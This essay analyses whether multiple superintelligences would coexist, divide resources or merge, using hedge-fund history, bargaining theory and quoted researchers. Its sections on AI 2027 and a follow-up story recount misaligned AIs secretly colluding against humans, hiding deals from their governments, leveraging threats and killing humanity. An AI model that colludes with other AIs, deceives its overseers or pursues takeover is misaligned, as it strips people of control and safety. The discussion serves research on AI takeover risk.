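Rival funds can coexist when they trade different assets or hold them for different lengths of time. One firm may hold a share for less than a second and another for a year. Both can benefit from the same trade, because the fast firm profits from a small gap between the buying and selling price while the slow firm expects the share to rise by much more over the year. A specialist in Japanese government bonds hardly competes with a specialist in American drug companies.

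Some advantages depend on physical infrastructure. Microwaves travel through air about 50 percent faster than light travels through glass fiber, so trading firms use chains of microwave towers to carry prices between the exchanges in Chicago and those in New Jersey. Good tower sites are scarce, and the profit from being first is limited. tmychow describes three main groups of networks on this route. Several fierce competitors, including Citadel Securities and Jane Street, share one, while Jump Trading and Virtu run another together. A newcomer could spend heavily on a fourth network and gain only a tiny advantage that its rivals might soon match.

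XTX, a London trading firm, instead competed on predicting prices. It invested heavily in computing and, according to tmychow, became the largest market maker in European shares within a few years. An established firm can be almost unbeatable at one kind of trading and still lose business to a firm that finds another way to make money in the same market. Hedge funds also face well-funded newcomers. Bobby Jain and Diego Megia each raised more than $5 billion for new firms in 2024, according to Hedgeweek.

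### How coexistence fails

Funds can fail together despite the forces that keep any one of them from taking over. A fund that trades with borrowed money has to give its lenders collateral. When its assets fall in price, the lenders ask for more collateral, and the fund may have to sell assets to raise the cash. The sales push prices down further, which hurts every other fund with the same holdings and may force some of them to sell too.

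Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund whose partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics, failed this way in 1998. It looked for pairs of similar bonds with slightly different prices and bet that the prices would converge. Each bet made little, so the fund borrowed heavily to multiply the gains. By late 1997 rivals had copied many of its trades and good opportunities were scarcer. LTCM returned about $2.7 billion to its investors but kept most of its positions, which made it more dependent on borrowing. It began 1998 with about $4.8 billion of capital and roughly $125 billion of assets, so a 4 percent fall in the value of those assets could wipe it out.

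In August 1998 Russia defaulted on some of its debt. Investors rushed into the safest bonds, and prices that LTCM expected to converge moved apart. Other firms with the same trades were selling too. By late September the fund had lost about $4.6 billion for the year. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York called together the fund's main lenders and trading partners. Fourteen of them put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90 percent of the fund, because they feared that a sudden sale of its holdings would damage them too.

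The failure of August 2007 was quicker. Many funds that picked stocks with computer models lost heavily in a week when the broad market barely moved. The strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated lost 6.85 percent in the three days from August 7 to 9, then regained 5.92 percent on August 10. With eight dollars of positions for each dollar of capital, which they thought typical of such funds, the loss would have been about 27 percent. They suggested that at least one large fund sold its holdings in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages, and moved prices against everyone with similar positions. Others then cut their positions, which deepened the losses. The rebound on the fourth day fits this account, since prices should recover once forced selling stops. Khandani and Lo inferred this from stock prices, without seeing the funds' trades.

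Crowded trades unwound again in 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had started the fund Situational Awareness about two years earlier, and it had grown to more than $20 billion by making large bets on AI stocks with borrowed money. When the stocks fell in July, the fund's lenders demanded collateral, and it sold most of its stock portfolio to Citadel (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness's Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*, 2026). Citadel paid less than the market price, according to Peck, and Risk.net later gave Citadel an award for unwinding the positions at a profit (*Hedge fund of the year*, 2026).

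Losses were more widespread in October. On October 22, funds that pick stocks by judgment lost an average of 1.4 percent, those that use models lost 1.3 percent and multi-strategy funds lost 1.9 percent, according to Goldman Sachs data in *Inflows Do Not Diversify a Crowded Book*. It was the first day since the pandemic on which all three groups lost more than 1 percent. Hedgeweek reported that Millennium lost 2.3 percent over the month and the AI-focused Value Aligned Research Advisors lost 33 percent, while Citadel's main fund gained 1.7 percent. Such a shock can leave the strongest firms with a larger share of the market even though they took no action against the others.

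### Courts, lenders and regulators

All of these firms operate under authorities stronger than any of them, but superintelligences may not. Courts enforce the firms' contracts and punish theft. Exchanges set the rules of trading. Clearing houses stand between buyers and sellers and collect collateral so that if one firm fails, the other side of its trades still gets paid.

Lenders have more direct control over the funds, because they can limit how fast a fund grows by refusing to lend it more. Hedge fund financing reached $8.04 trillion at the end of 2025, according to Risk.net's *Hedge fund financing hits record $8 trillion despite year-end pullback*. A handful of banks, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Barclays and BNP Paribas, provide much of this kind of credit, and Hedgeweek reported that the ratings agency S&P Global had warned about how heavily funds rely on them. *Inflows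 Do Not Diversify a Crowded Book* describes how Barclays reached its internal limits during the AI rally and encouraged some clients to add short positions, which reduced the net amount they needed to borrow.

Regulators watch for risks to the whole system and sometimes step in. Besides arranging the LTCM rescue, the Federal Reserve intervened in 2020 after hedge funds' sales of government bonds helped disrupt markets around the world. American regulators learn about the funds' borrowing and holdings mainly from a confidential report called Form PF. In April 2026 the CFTC and SEC proposed raising the filing threshold for advisers from $150 million to $1 billion, and the threshold for a large hedge fund adviser from $1.5 billion to $10 billion (*Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers*, 2026). The largest firms would still report in detail, but regulators would see less of the smaller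 funds that may hold the same trades.

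## The view that a few would coexist as rivals

Superintelligences might coexist because each specializes, as hedge funds do, in a field that rivals find too expensive to enter. They might also coexist as the great powers of Europe did, with the weaker ones joining forces whenever one grew too strong. Both arguments rest on theory and analogy. Today's AI companies offer some evidence, but their models are not superintelligent.

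### Specialties that are expensive to copy

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025) that several superintelligences will probably appear at about the same time. By superintelligence he means a system that can learn any job very quickly, not one that already knows every job. He compares it to a brilliant 15-year-old who still has to learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

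In Sutskever's account, one company puts such a learner to work, others build something similar, and prices fall, as has happened with earlier AI models. Each company then uses a lot of computing power and experience to become excellent at one kind of work, such as litigation. A rival could learn the same work, but it chooses something else because catching up would take so much computing power and experience.

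Patel objected that this requires several companies to get the learner at about the same time. He said a company that got it first could have a different copy learn each job in the economy. Earlier in the interview he had said that the copies could pool what they learned, which people cannot do, so one model might become superintelligent without recursive self-improvement. Sutskever called the objection valid but said his "strong intuition" was that it would not go that way.

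Who is right may depend on how much computing power the first company has. Suppose the economy has 200 fields worth learning, each takes six months to learn, and the leader is three months ahead. If the leader's computers can handle only 20 fields at a time, it is halfway through those 20 when its rival starts, and the other 180 are still open. If they can handle all 200, it is halfway through every field by then, and none is still open. Companies would therefore specialize as Sutskever describes only if computing power is scarce or the lead is very short.

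They also depend on learning being hard to transfer. Unlike a person's skill, an AI system's skill is stored in files that can be copied. A rival that steals the files, or trains its own system on the specialist's answers, avoids much of the cost that was supposed to keep it out.

Sutskever does say that extra copies of a single mind add less than minds that think differently, which is a reason to doubt that copies could do everything. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) develops this idea. It draws on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which diverse groups can outperform groups of experts on hard problems because their members get stuck in different places. It also gives the example of stomach ulcers. A study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and most researchers moved on, but a few kept working on the idea and turned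 out to be right. A lone superintelligence might give up on such an idea too early. However, the varied minds don't have to be rivals. The superintelligence's owner could build a team of varied agents, which is roughly what Singer and Garzino Demo recommend.

### Weaker systems against a leader

Beren Millidge expects coexistence for a different reason. He compares the rivalry to *Civilization*, a video game in which players build empires. More land supports more cities, which produce more research and soldiers, which win more land. Against computer-controlled opponents, a player who gets ahead usually keeps pulling ahead until victory is all but certain. Human opponents anticipate this and unite against the leader. After many rounds of diplomacy, the players tend to form two evenly matched alliances. Millidge thinks superintelligences would be at least as alert to the danger of one rival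 pulling ahead. If none gains a decisive strategic advantage early on, he expects a "somewhat stable AGI oligopoly".

Suppose one system has 40 percent of all capability and three others have 20 percent each. If strengths add up, the leader can beat any one of the others but not all three together. But the leader can offer one of them a share of the winnings, which would give the pair 60 percent. Each of the three would also prefer to let the other two do the fighting.

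A coalition that only defends itself may just delay the outcome. If one system doubles its capability every five months and its rivals double theirs every six, its capability relative to each rival doubles every 30 months. Starting level with four such rivals, it would match any two of them combined after 30 months and all four combined after five years. The coalition therefore has to slow the leader, perhaps by refusing to sell it chips, or hope that growth runs into diminishing returns. Millidge leans toward diminishing returns but considers the question very uncertain.

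He also concedes that coalitions work better in games than they did in history, because players can talk instantly and care mostly about winning, while rulers communicated slowly and had other goals too. He thinks coalitions became the main obstacle to a world empire only around the 17th and 18th centuries, and that internal problems were the main limit on empires before then. Superintelligences could communicate as easily as players do, but nobody knows whether they would care as much about relative power.

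Small hedge funds have no such protection, because they do not band together to hold back Citadel. The balance-of-power argument could therefore be right even if the comparison with finance fails.

### Why some people prefer many systems

Sam Altman's case for many systems is mostly about which future would be better. He made it in October 2026 on the Cheeky Pint podcast episode *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026). Parekh reports that Altman would rather see a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence join society than one with an IQ of a trillion. Altman argues that society, for all its flaws, is robust because many people cooperate and keep each other in check. He used to worry that AI was heading toward one centralized mind, but now finds teams of agents that check and compete with one another more promising, and says OpenAI will push for them.

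The number of separate sets of goals matters more than the number of agents. A trillion slightly superhuman agents differ from a few superintelligences, and they might not be independent. If they were all copies of one company's model with the same goals, they could act together and would be closer to a singleton than to a society.

A month later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies jointly limit the intelligence of their systems and add new protections before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). These limits would help rivals coexist by keeping any system from getting far ahead. Sutskever also told Patel that a cap on the most powerful system would help, though he did not know how to impose one. But Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) reports that Altman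 has also told employees that OpenAI cannot give up its competitive edge while it waits for everyone to agree, an argument every other company can make too.

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues from political history in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*. He says that plural societies have been more resilient than others and have done more for their people's freedom and well-being, while some of the worst catastrophes of the last century came from too much power in too few hands. He thinks the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, so anyone who wants a singleton has to provide the stronger evidence. In a later interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (November 2026), he added that people could use rival AIs to check one another. He said he would reconsider if he believed that one AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction.

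These are reasons to want many systems, but the world could still end up with one. Naam also offers evidence that AI is not becoming a monopoly, which is more relevant to whether rivals would last.

### Whether AI has anything like capacity

A hedge fund's strategy stops being profitable when too much money goes into it. Individual markets for AI have a similar limit, because a company can sell only so much legal advice before the price falls. But a company that reaches the limit in one market can keep growing by moving into another.

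The LessWrong post *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate* extends this argument to a world where everyone with money asks a powerful AI to earn the highest possible return. The agents think alike, so they find the same opportunities, and the leaders in each market leave no gaps for newcomers. Human companies become slow and distracted as they grow, but an AI company can copy itself and give every new business its full attention. The fastest-growing company therefore keeps buying into the next best market until it owns everything worth owning. Millidge similarly argues that a very large AI organization could avoid much of the confusion that weakens large human ones, because its parts might exchange terabytes a second while people exchange only a few words.

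The argument is weaker if all the agents can see what is happening, since the slower ones could refuse to sell to the fastest or join forces. The post also includes the caveat that even a superintelligence probably could not predict returns precisely in a world full of rivals. An early leader might owe its position to luck and lose it the same way. Still, limited capacity seems to constrain AI companies much less than hedge funds.

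Extra spending on research brings smaller and smaller gains, and Goldstein and Salib (2026) build their case on this in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. A natural monopoly is an industry in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. The condition is C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of producing a quantity and the total Q is split into Q₁ and Q₂. Railroads are the usual example, since a second track between the same towns is mostly waste. AI looks similar, because training a leading model is very expensive and answering one more question is cheap.

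Goldstein and Salib reply that only the best model is so expensive. Each further gain in capability requires multiplying the computing power, while better algorithms keep reducing the cost of reaching a given level. A follower can therefore match the best model about six months later for a fraction of the price, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Goldstein and Salib expect this to continue indefinitely, and they doubt that a large user base will give one company a growing advantage. Companies now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems in virtual environments and training strengthens whatever worked. Good environments matter more for this than user data.

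This argument is strong on prices but much weaker on power, because a model that matches the leader six months late can be an excellent product and still arrive too late to defend anyone. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a leader with a six-month head start wins if it can attack in less than six months. Goldstein and Salib also limit their claim to general-purpose models and set aside the markets for chips and cloud computing.

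Access to physical inputs such as chips and data centers may be the real limit on how many systems can compete. The newsletter Forward Future predicts that shortages of these inputs will favor whoever controls the supply in the short run. High prices should attract new suppliers over time, but the weaker systems may not last long enough to buy from them.

### Whether secrets last

Hedge funds protect their specialties partly through secrecy, which is harder for AI companies. tmychow points out that California, home to many of them, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The state also has an open technical culture. Releasing a product gives competitors some information even when the method behind it stays secret. Sutskever told Patel that other companies would not know how a new kind of learner worked, but would know that it was possible and start looking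 for a way to build one.

Companies do try to keep their methods secret. Sutskever refused to describe his ideas about how machines could learn more like people, and said that researchers no longer discuss every idea freely. If AI systems take over most of the research, fewer people will know the important methods and be able to take them to a competitor. Competitors may then get more of these methods through hacking than through people changing jobs.

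Leaks make a single winner less likely because they keep rivals close behind the leader. But they also make it harder for any company to keep a specialty, which pushes all of them into the same contest. AI companies might stay level because they all know nearly the same things, unlike hedge funds, which can keep to separate specialties because each knows something the others don't. If so, the amount each AI company can spend matters more.

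### AI companies compared with trading firms

tmychow makes this argument about the AI companies themselves. They hire from the same pool of people as trading firms, and at first glance they could divide the field as trading firms divide asset classes. Several startups have tried to. Magic promoted a model that could read enormous amounts of text at once, Cohere concentrated on business customers, and Mistral emphasized privacy.

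tmychow doubts that such niches last, because a general increase in computing power has usually beaten special knowledge of a field. The cost of keeping up also rises quickly. GPT-4 cost about $63 million to train. Writing in 2025, tmychow estimated that continuing at the same pace would require a $19 billion training run by 2028, in data centers that cost $152 billion to $304 billion to build.

Rising costs can leave an industry with only a few producers, as happened in chip manufacturing. In the early 2000s, 26 factories or firms could make what was then an advanced generation of chips. By 2020 only three could make the newer 7-nanometer generation, and the Taiwanese company TSMC has since taken about two-thirds of the world market.

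tmychow sets out three scenarios for AI companies. If models stop improving, free open-weight models catch up, and most of the money goes to whoever has the most popular product, perhaps as a near-monopoly like Google's in web search. If models keep improving but more slowly, through occasional research breakthroughs, each company finds a niche and an oligopoly forms. If more computing power keeps producing better models all the way to human-level AI, costs drive most companies out and only a few survive. tmychow bets on this outcome.

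The comparison with trading firms therefore holds only if progress slows. tmychow also briefly considers the case where AI reaches superintelligence. Even an ordinary AI company might then be worth a fortune, but it is unclear whether property rights and investment returns would still mean what they do now.

Goldstein and Salib think training costs are no barrier to competition, while tmychow thinks they will drive most companies out. Both could be partly right, with three or four companies in the lead and many cheaper competitors a few months behind, which is roughly how the industry looks today.

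### Whether today's models are specializing

The best public data on what people use each company's models for come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. *State of AI* (2026) analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens (word fragments) of this traffic and found that coding and creative roleplay were especially popular. The investor Tunguz (2025) published a breakdown by company for November 2025.

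| Models from | Most common use | Next most common |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Programming, 60% | Roleplay, 10% |
| xAI | Programming, 45% | Research and summaries, 15% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Programming, 27% | Roleplay, 18% |
| Google | Roleplay, 25% | Programming, 20% |

The companies differ, but they have not divided the market. Programming comes first or second for all four, and the two most specialized companies specialize in the same thing. The figures come from OpenRouter, whose customers are unusually willing to switch, and they leave out everyone who buys directly from an AI company.

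Some differences have lasted longer than the models behind them. When tmychow looked at OpenRouter in early 2025, an Anthropic model led in programming and a Google model in roleplay, which fits the pattern in the table. Individual models typically spent only three weeks among the five most used. A lead in a whole category can shrink quickly too. DeepSeek had nearly 80 percent of the traffic to open-weight models in early 2025, according to Tunguz, and later had 40 percent.

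The share of large companies using at least three model families rose from 68 to 81 percent, according to Messer's *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (2026). This could mean that different models are good at different things, or only that buyers don't want to depend on one supplier. Normal Tech's *Up the Stack* (2026) describes the models as largely undifferentiated and easy to swap, which fits the second explanation better.

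Test scores show more convergence than specialization. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single number for general ability predicts most of a model's results on 39 tests. "Claudiness" is a joking name for the main remaining pattern, a mix of strengths and weaknesses typical of Anthropic's Claude models. Epoch AI cautions that comparing models released years apart exaggerates how closely the scores on different tests track each other, because newer models do better at almost everything. The current leaders still differ, with GPT-6.2 Astra strong in finance and weak in software engineering.

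Sutskever thinks models are alike because companies start by training them on much the same text, and differ because each company then chooses its own problems for reinforcement learning. If so, models should become more specialized as companies put more of their computing power into reinforcement learning. That would support his prediction, although a company with enough computers could train on its rivals' problems too.

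Rivals have been quick to catch up. In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, Naam counted 14 changes of the top-ranked model in the year to March 2026, about one every 26 days, and only four companies held the top spot. He put the best open-weight models about three months behind, close to the 93 days Raschka measured in December. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, DeLong discusses a claim that the top model's margin on Epoch AI's index had shrunk from 26 to 6 percent. But the index has no natural zero point, so a percentage margin on it is hard to interpret.

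Naam also wrote that no AI company had shown it could turn a lead into faster progress. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration makes that claim much harder to defend, though Anthropic's rivals may have sped up too.

### What hedge funds cannot do to each other

The largest difference from hedge funds is that a superintelligence might destroy a competitor by deleting it or wrecking its chips, as in the "Eliezer plan" that Altman described to employees, according to The Information. A fund can hire away a rival's staff, sue it or crowd into its trades, but the rival usually survives unless it has borrowed too much. A superintelligence that has lost everything cannot retaliate a year later, the way a fund can when a rival enters its market, so each superintelligence has much more reason to strike first.

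Hedge funds also change slowly, and the expense of entering a new market helps keep them in separate markets. A superintelligence might rewrite its own software in days or copy a specialist it already has. Rivals well defended against the version they studied last month could be helpless against the current one. The same speed would help a weaker system catch up if it could find out what the leader had changed.

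Finally, hedge funds operate under courts, banks and regulators that none of them controls. Superintelligences might face similar limits at first, while they still need power stations and chip factories that people run. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a joint standards body, which they expect to launch in late 2026 or early 2027, but Huxiu reports that they disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. A body that had to restrain superintelligences would need far more power than this one, perhaps enough to make it a singleton.

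Given these differences, the hedge-fund comparison is a fair guide to companies selling AI under working governments, but it is of little use for superintelligences that could attack one another and had no authority above them. Millidge's balance-of-power argument fits that case better, though it works only if defense is strong enough for a coalition to form in time.

### How long it might last

None of these writers estimates how many years coexistence would last. Millidge thinks it could last indefinitely and survive random shocks, provided that growth has diminishing returns and the systems keep balancing against whichever is strongest. Sutskever is less sure that anything lasts, and points out that political arrangements eventually stop working and others replace them.

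A sharp acceleration could end this coexistence quickly, because a three-month lead that matters little when capability doubles every year could be decisive if capability doubled every week. A new method of attack that no rival could block would have the same effect, even without any acceleration. A steady difference in growth rates would take longer, as in the example with four rivals, where it took five years.

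AI companies could also run out of money before any of this happens. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those that hit the railroads could let the dominant AI companies absorb weaker ones unless regulators act first. This danger lasts as long as AI companies depend on investors.

Millidge thinks the decisive contest in the very long run may be over space. A system that could not destroy its rivals might still be strong enough to stop them from launching probes to other stars. It would have to keep this up for thousands or perhaps millions of years, until its own colonies were too well established to dislodge. If several systems managed to launch probes, distance would protect each of them and coexistence might become permanent.

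Millidge also suggests that the rivals might agree to end the stalemate. They could share the universe in proportion to the power each had on Earth, and put into growth the resources they would otherwise use to guard against one another.

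## The view that they would divide the world or merge

A war between superintelligences would destroy chips, power plants and other things that both sides want. Some peaceful division should therefore leave both better off than a war would, which is the main reason to expect a deal. The political scientist James Fearon made this argument about human states in 1995 and also explained why states fight anyway. The argument is purely theoretical and assumes that the two sides can divide what they would fight over.

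### What each side saves by not fighting

Suppose systems A and B both want the same 100 units of resources. A war would destroy 20 units, and the winner would take the other 80. If A has a 70 percent chance of winning, it gets 0.7 × 80 = 56 units from a war on average, and B gets 0.3 × 80 = 24. These two figures are the disagreement point, which is what each system expects to get without an agreement.

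A should prefer any split that gives it more than 56 units, and B should prefer any that gives it more than 24. The bargaining range for A's share is therefore 56 to 76 units. It is 20 units wide because a war would destroy 20.

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose one split from the range. His rule picks the split that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. If A gets x units, A gains x − 56 and B gains 76 − x, and the product (x − 56)(76 − x) is largest when x is 66. A gets 66 units and B gets 34, so each gets 10 units more than it expected from a war. Nash derived the rule from a few conditions, including that the parties waste nothing and that parties in identical positions get identical shares.

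The table applies Nash's rule to wars that destroy different amounts. A's chance of winning is always 70 percent.

| Units a war destroys | A expects from war | B expects from war | A's share of a deal | B's share of a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.5 | 28.5 | 69 | 31 |
| 20 | 56 | 24 | 66 | 34 |
| 50 | 35 | 15 | 60 | 40 |
| 80 | 14 | 6 | 54 | 46 |

The weaker side gets a better deal when war is more destructive. This gives B a reason to build weapons that would ruin what A wants, even if they would hardly improve B's chance of winning.

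The division also depends on attitudes to risk. Suppose B values resources by their square root, so that four times as much is only twice as good. B then has more to fear from a gamble, and in the 20-unit war Nash's rule gives it only about 23 units, slightly less than it would win on average by fighting.

Two systems could both want a deal and still disagree about which deal is fair. Gatlen, in an online response to the scenario *AI 2027*, imagines a war with a 50 percent chance of destroying both AIs, a 40 percent chance that the stronger one wins and a 10 percent chance that the weaker one does. The AIs could instead hold a lottery, with an 80 percent chance for the stronger and 20 percent for the weaker, and delete the loser. This keeps the four-to-one ratio of their chances of winning the war. Nash's bargaining rule would split the avoided 50 percent chance of mutual destruction equally,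 giving them chances of 65 and 35 percent. Both lotteries are better than war for both sides, but the choice between them changes each side's chance of survival by 15 percentage points.

The bargaining range can also disappear if the sides disagree about who would win. If A thinks it has a 90 percent chance and B thinks its own chance is 40 percent, A expects 72 units from a war and B expects 32. Together they expect 104 units, but there are only 100 to divide. Fearon pointed out that states have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the same would be true of superintelligences, and they doubt that either side could trust the other to keep a bargain. Superintelligences might judge their chances better than generals do, but a system that proves its strength by revealing how a weapon works may also help its rival defend against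 that weapon.

### Territories, industries and distant stars

The main forms of deal differ in what each system has to give up and in what the arrangement costs to maintain.

| Form of deal | What each system keeps | What each gives up | Main continuing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate territories | Its goals, its forces and a complete economy | Everything beyond the border | Guarding the border |
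| Separate industries | Its goals and control of something the other needs | Self-sufficiency | Bargaining over prices and supply |
| Shares of distant space | Its goals and a claim on future resources | The rest of the stars | Making sure the other side still honors the claim later |
| Merger | A weight on its goals in the new system | Its separate existence and any chance to withdraw | Very little, if the new system works as designed |

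Systems that want different things can do better than an even split of everything. Suppose A values Earth at 50 and the rest of space at 50, while B values Earth at 5 and space at 95. If they split both equally, each gets 50. If A takes all of Earth and a quarter of space, A gets 62.5 and B gets 71.25. Space is also so large that a small percentage of it could settle a dispute over almost anything nearby. However, B would be giving up its half of Earth now for stars it might not reach for centuries.

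Dividing the world by industry wastes some of what the systems could earn, because monopolies in different industries each add a markup when they supply each other. If they merged, they could supply each other at cost. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, touches on this in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019).

Suppose A makes all the chips, B makes all the electricity, and each unit of computing needs one unit of each. Production is free, and customers buy 100 − P units of computing when the total price is P. If A and B set their prices separately, each charges about 33. They sell about 33 units and earn about 2,222 between them. A single owner of both would charge 50 in total, sell 50 units and earn 2,500. A and B could get the same result by agreeing on prices, but they might have to renegotiate whenever technology or demand changed.

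### Merging into one system

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) started with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but the owners of a larger company have more trouble making sure its managers and staff work in the owners' interest.

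Dai thought AIs could avoid this second problem. Two of them could build a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then give it everything they know and own. They would need to check the new AI only once, while building it. Dai expected this to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, and concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

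Minds that cannot merge could instead rewrite themselves to pursue the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so. Dai noted that this process might stop when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain.

The merged system would try to maximize

w·U_A + (1 − w)·U_B,

where U_A and U_B score how good an outcome is for A and for B, and w is the weight on A's goals. The weight is not the same as A's share of the resources. If each score rises by one point per unit of resources and w is 0.66, the new system spends all 100 units on A's goals, because a unit adds 0.66 there and only 0.34 on B's goals. B would never agree to that.

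The formula produces a compromise when extra resources matter less to a goal that already has plenty. If each score rises with the logarithm of resources, a weight of 0.66 on A's goals puts 66 of every 100 units into them and 34 into B's. Without such diminishing returns, the parents would have to write the division into the new system's instructions, or draw lots for whose goals it pursues.

### When the parents disagree about the facts

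The economist John Harsanyi showed that when everyone has the same beliefs, a plan maximizes some fixed weighted sum of the parties' goals if nobody can improve it for one party without hurting another. Critch and Russell (2017) proved in *Servant of Many Masters* that this no longer holds when beliefs differ.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each scores a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If they always split it, each gets 20. If they agree beforehand that Alice gets a red cake and Bob gets a green one, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No robot that puts fixed weights on their scores can give both of them an expected 27.

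Critch and Russell's rule multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability the party assigned to what the robot has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees that the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1, a ratio of nine to one. The robot then gives Alice the whole cake, as if she had won a bet with Bob about its color.

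Two superintelligences could make larger bets. Suppose A and B merge, giving A's goals a weight of 0.66 and B's a weight of 0.34. A thinks a new kind of star probe has an 80 percent chance of working, while B thinks it has a 40 percent chance. If the probe works, the weight on A's goals rises to about 0.80. If it fails, that weight falls to about 0.39 and B's goals get priority. Both like these terms because each expects its goals to end up with more weight than they started with, an average of 0.71 by A's estimate for its own goals and 0.45 by B's.

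The loser of such a bet would want to cancel it after learning the result. Critch and Russell point out that such a contract works only if the parties are still willing to uphold it afterwards. Merger has an advantage over a treaty here, because parents that have handed over everything and shut down cannot back out. But superintelligences with access to the same evidence might agree about almost everything, in which case the weights would hardly change.

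Critch and Russell imagined people, companies and countries as the owners of a shared AI. They hoped better terms for sharing would make countries less likely to race to build their own.

### When merger beats division

Suppose a division forces each system to spend 10 percent of its resources guarding against the other. A's 66 units are then worth about 59. A merger avoids this, but a design error might leave the new system pursuing neither original system's goals. If the merged system's weights would give each original system the same share as the division, both do better by merging when the chance of such an error is below 10 percent.

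Merger is also more attractive when the systems would otherwise trade constantly, or when their relative power is likely to change and tempt one to attack. Division makes more sense when they seldom need each other or cannot check the design of the system they would merge into, because they could not undo a bad merger the way they could redraw a bad border.

Gatlen doubts that a merger would be practical. The weaker system might not be able to tell whether the stronger one had hidden something in the successor. An AI's values are also spread through its whole network, so its builders cannot simply move them into another system. Gatlen thinks there is about a 90 percent chance that a superintelligence would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values accurately. That number is only a hunch, but nobody can yet write down a current model's goals in the form that Dai's merger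 needs.

### The deals in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), an American company called OpenBrain and a Chinese one called DeepCent both build superintelligences. The superintelligences merge in one ending and divide the world in the other. The scenario is a forecast written as fiction, so it illustrates these ideas but is not evidence for them.

In the ending where the United States keeps racing, neither OpenBrain's Agent-5 nor DeepCent's AI, DeepCent-2, shares humanity's values. They want different things but secretly agree in 2028 to support each other against humans. Each persuades its country to build new weapons, and in 2029 the AIs propose a peace deal in which both countries replace them with Consensus-1, a successor that the two systems design together. Consensus-1 supposedly wants everyone to flourish, but it inherits the two AIs'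 goals. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

In the other ending, the United States slows down and builds Safer-4, which is "aligned", meaning it pursues the goals its makers intended. DeepCent-2 is misaligned and secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. Safer-4's side is stronger, so it gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 cares little about Earth and would let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few more percent of space.

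They design Consensus-1 in this ending too, this time to enforce the division. Publicly, the agreement is a peace treaty between the two countries. Safer-4 tells the White House about the whole deal, while DeepCent-2 tells its government only about the treaty. Both countries then switch to chips that can run only Consensus-1. If one country backs out after replacing 30 percent of its chips, it has to fight that 30 percent as well as everything the other side has. This ending divides space, but an enforcer that neither party can overpower would make the result a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

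In AI Futures Project's follow-up story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, have spread through many countries' weapons systems. They put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent, yet they negotiate 75 percent of space for themselves. The aligned AI, Elara-3, gets Earth and the remaining 25 percent, which it manages for the United States and its allies.

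Under Nash's rule, a pair with a 10 percent chance of winning would get only 18 of 100 units if a war would destroy 20 and both sides cared only about the number of units. The misaligned pair gets more because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and would rather take a small share than risk losing everything. If aligned systems care about human lives and misaligned ones don't, humanity could lose most of the universe to threats even when its side is stronger.

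The new story also ends with the AIs building Consensus-1. Its author first tried two other endings, but both ran into problems. One left out Consensus-1, and in the other it enforced a treaty for many nations. He was unsure whether this reflected something about the world or his own lack of imagination, since he had taken the idea from *AI 2027*.

### Why several systems might be safer for people

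In the follow-up story, humanity gets a quarter of space because one of the three AIs is on its side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer several superintelligences to one for a similar reason. In their thought experiment, each new system has a one-in-ten chance of being friendly, so about a tenth of a large population of systems would be friendly.

If all the systems had equal shares, humanity would be choosing between a one-in-ten chance of getting everything under a single ruler and a near-certain tenth of it under many. The two options are equal on average, but a tenth of the reachable universe is far more than people need to survive, so most people should prefer the near-certain tenth.

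Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that humanity might have some influence even if most of the systems were misaligned, as small countries do when they join coalitions. They worry most that the systems would fight a long and pointless war in which people became "civilian casualties", so they prefer several systems only tentatively.

A division agreement would remove the danger of war, but it could also remove the rivalry that makes a small ally worth having. Two systems competing for power might both want human help, but they may not need it once they have settled their differences.

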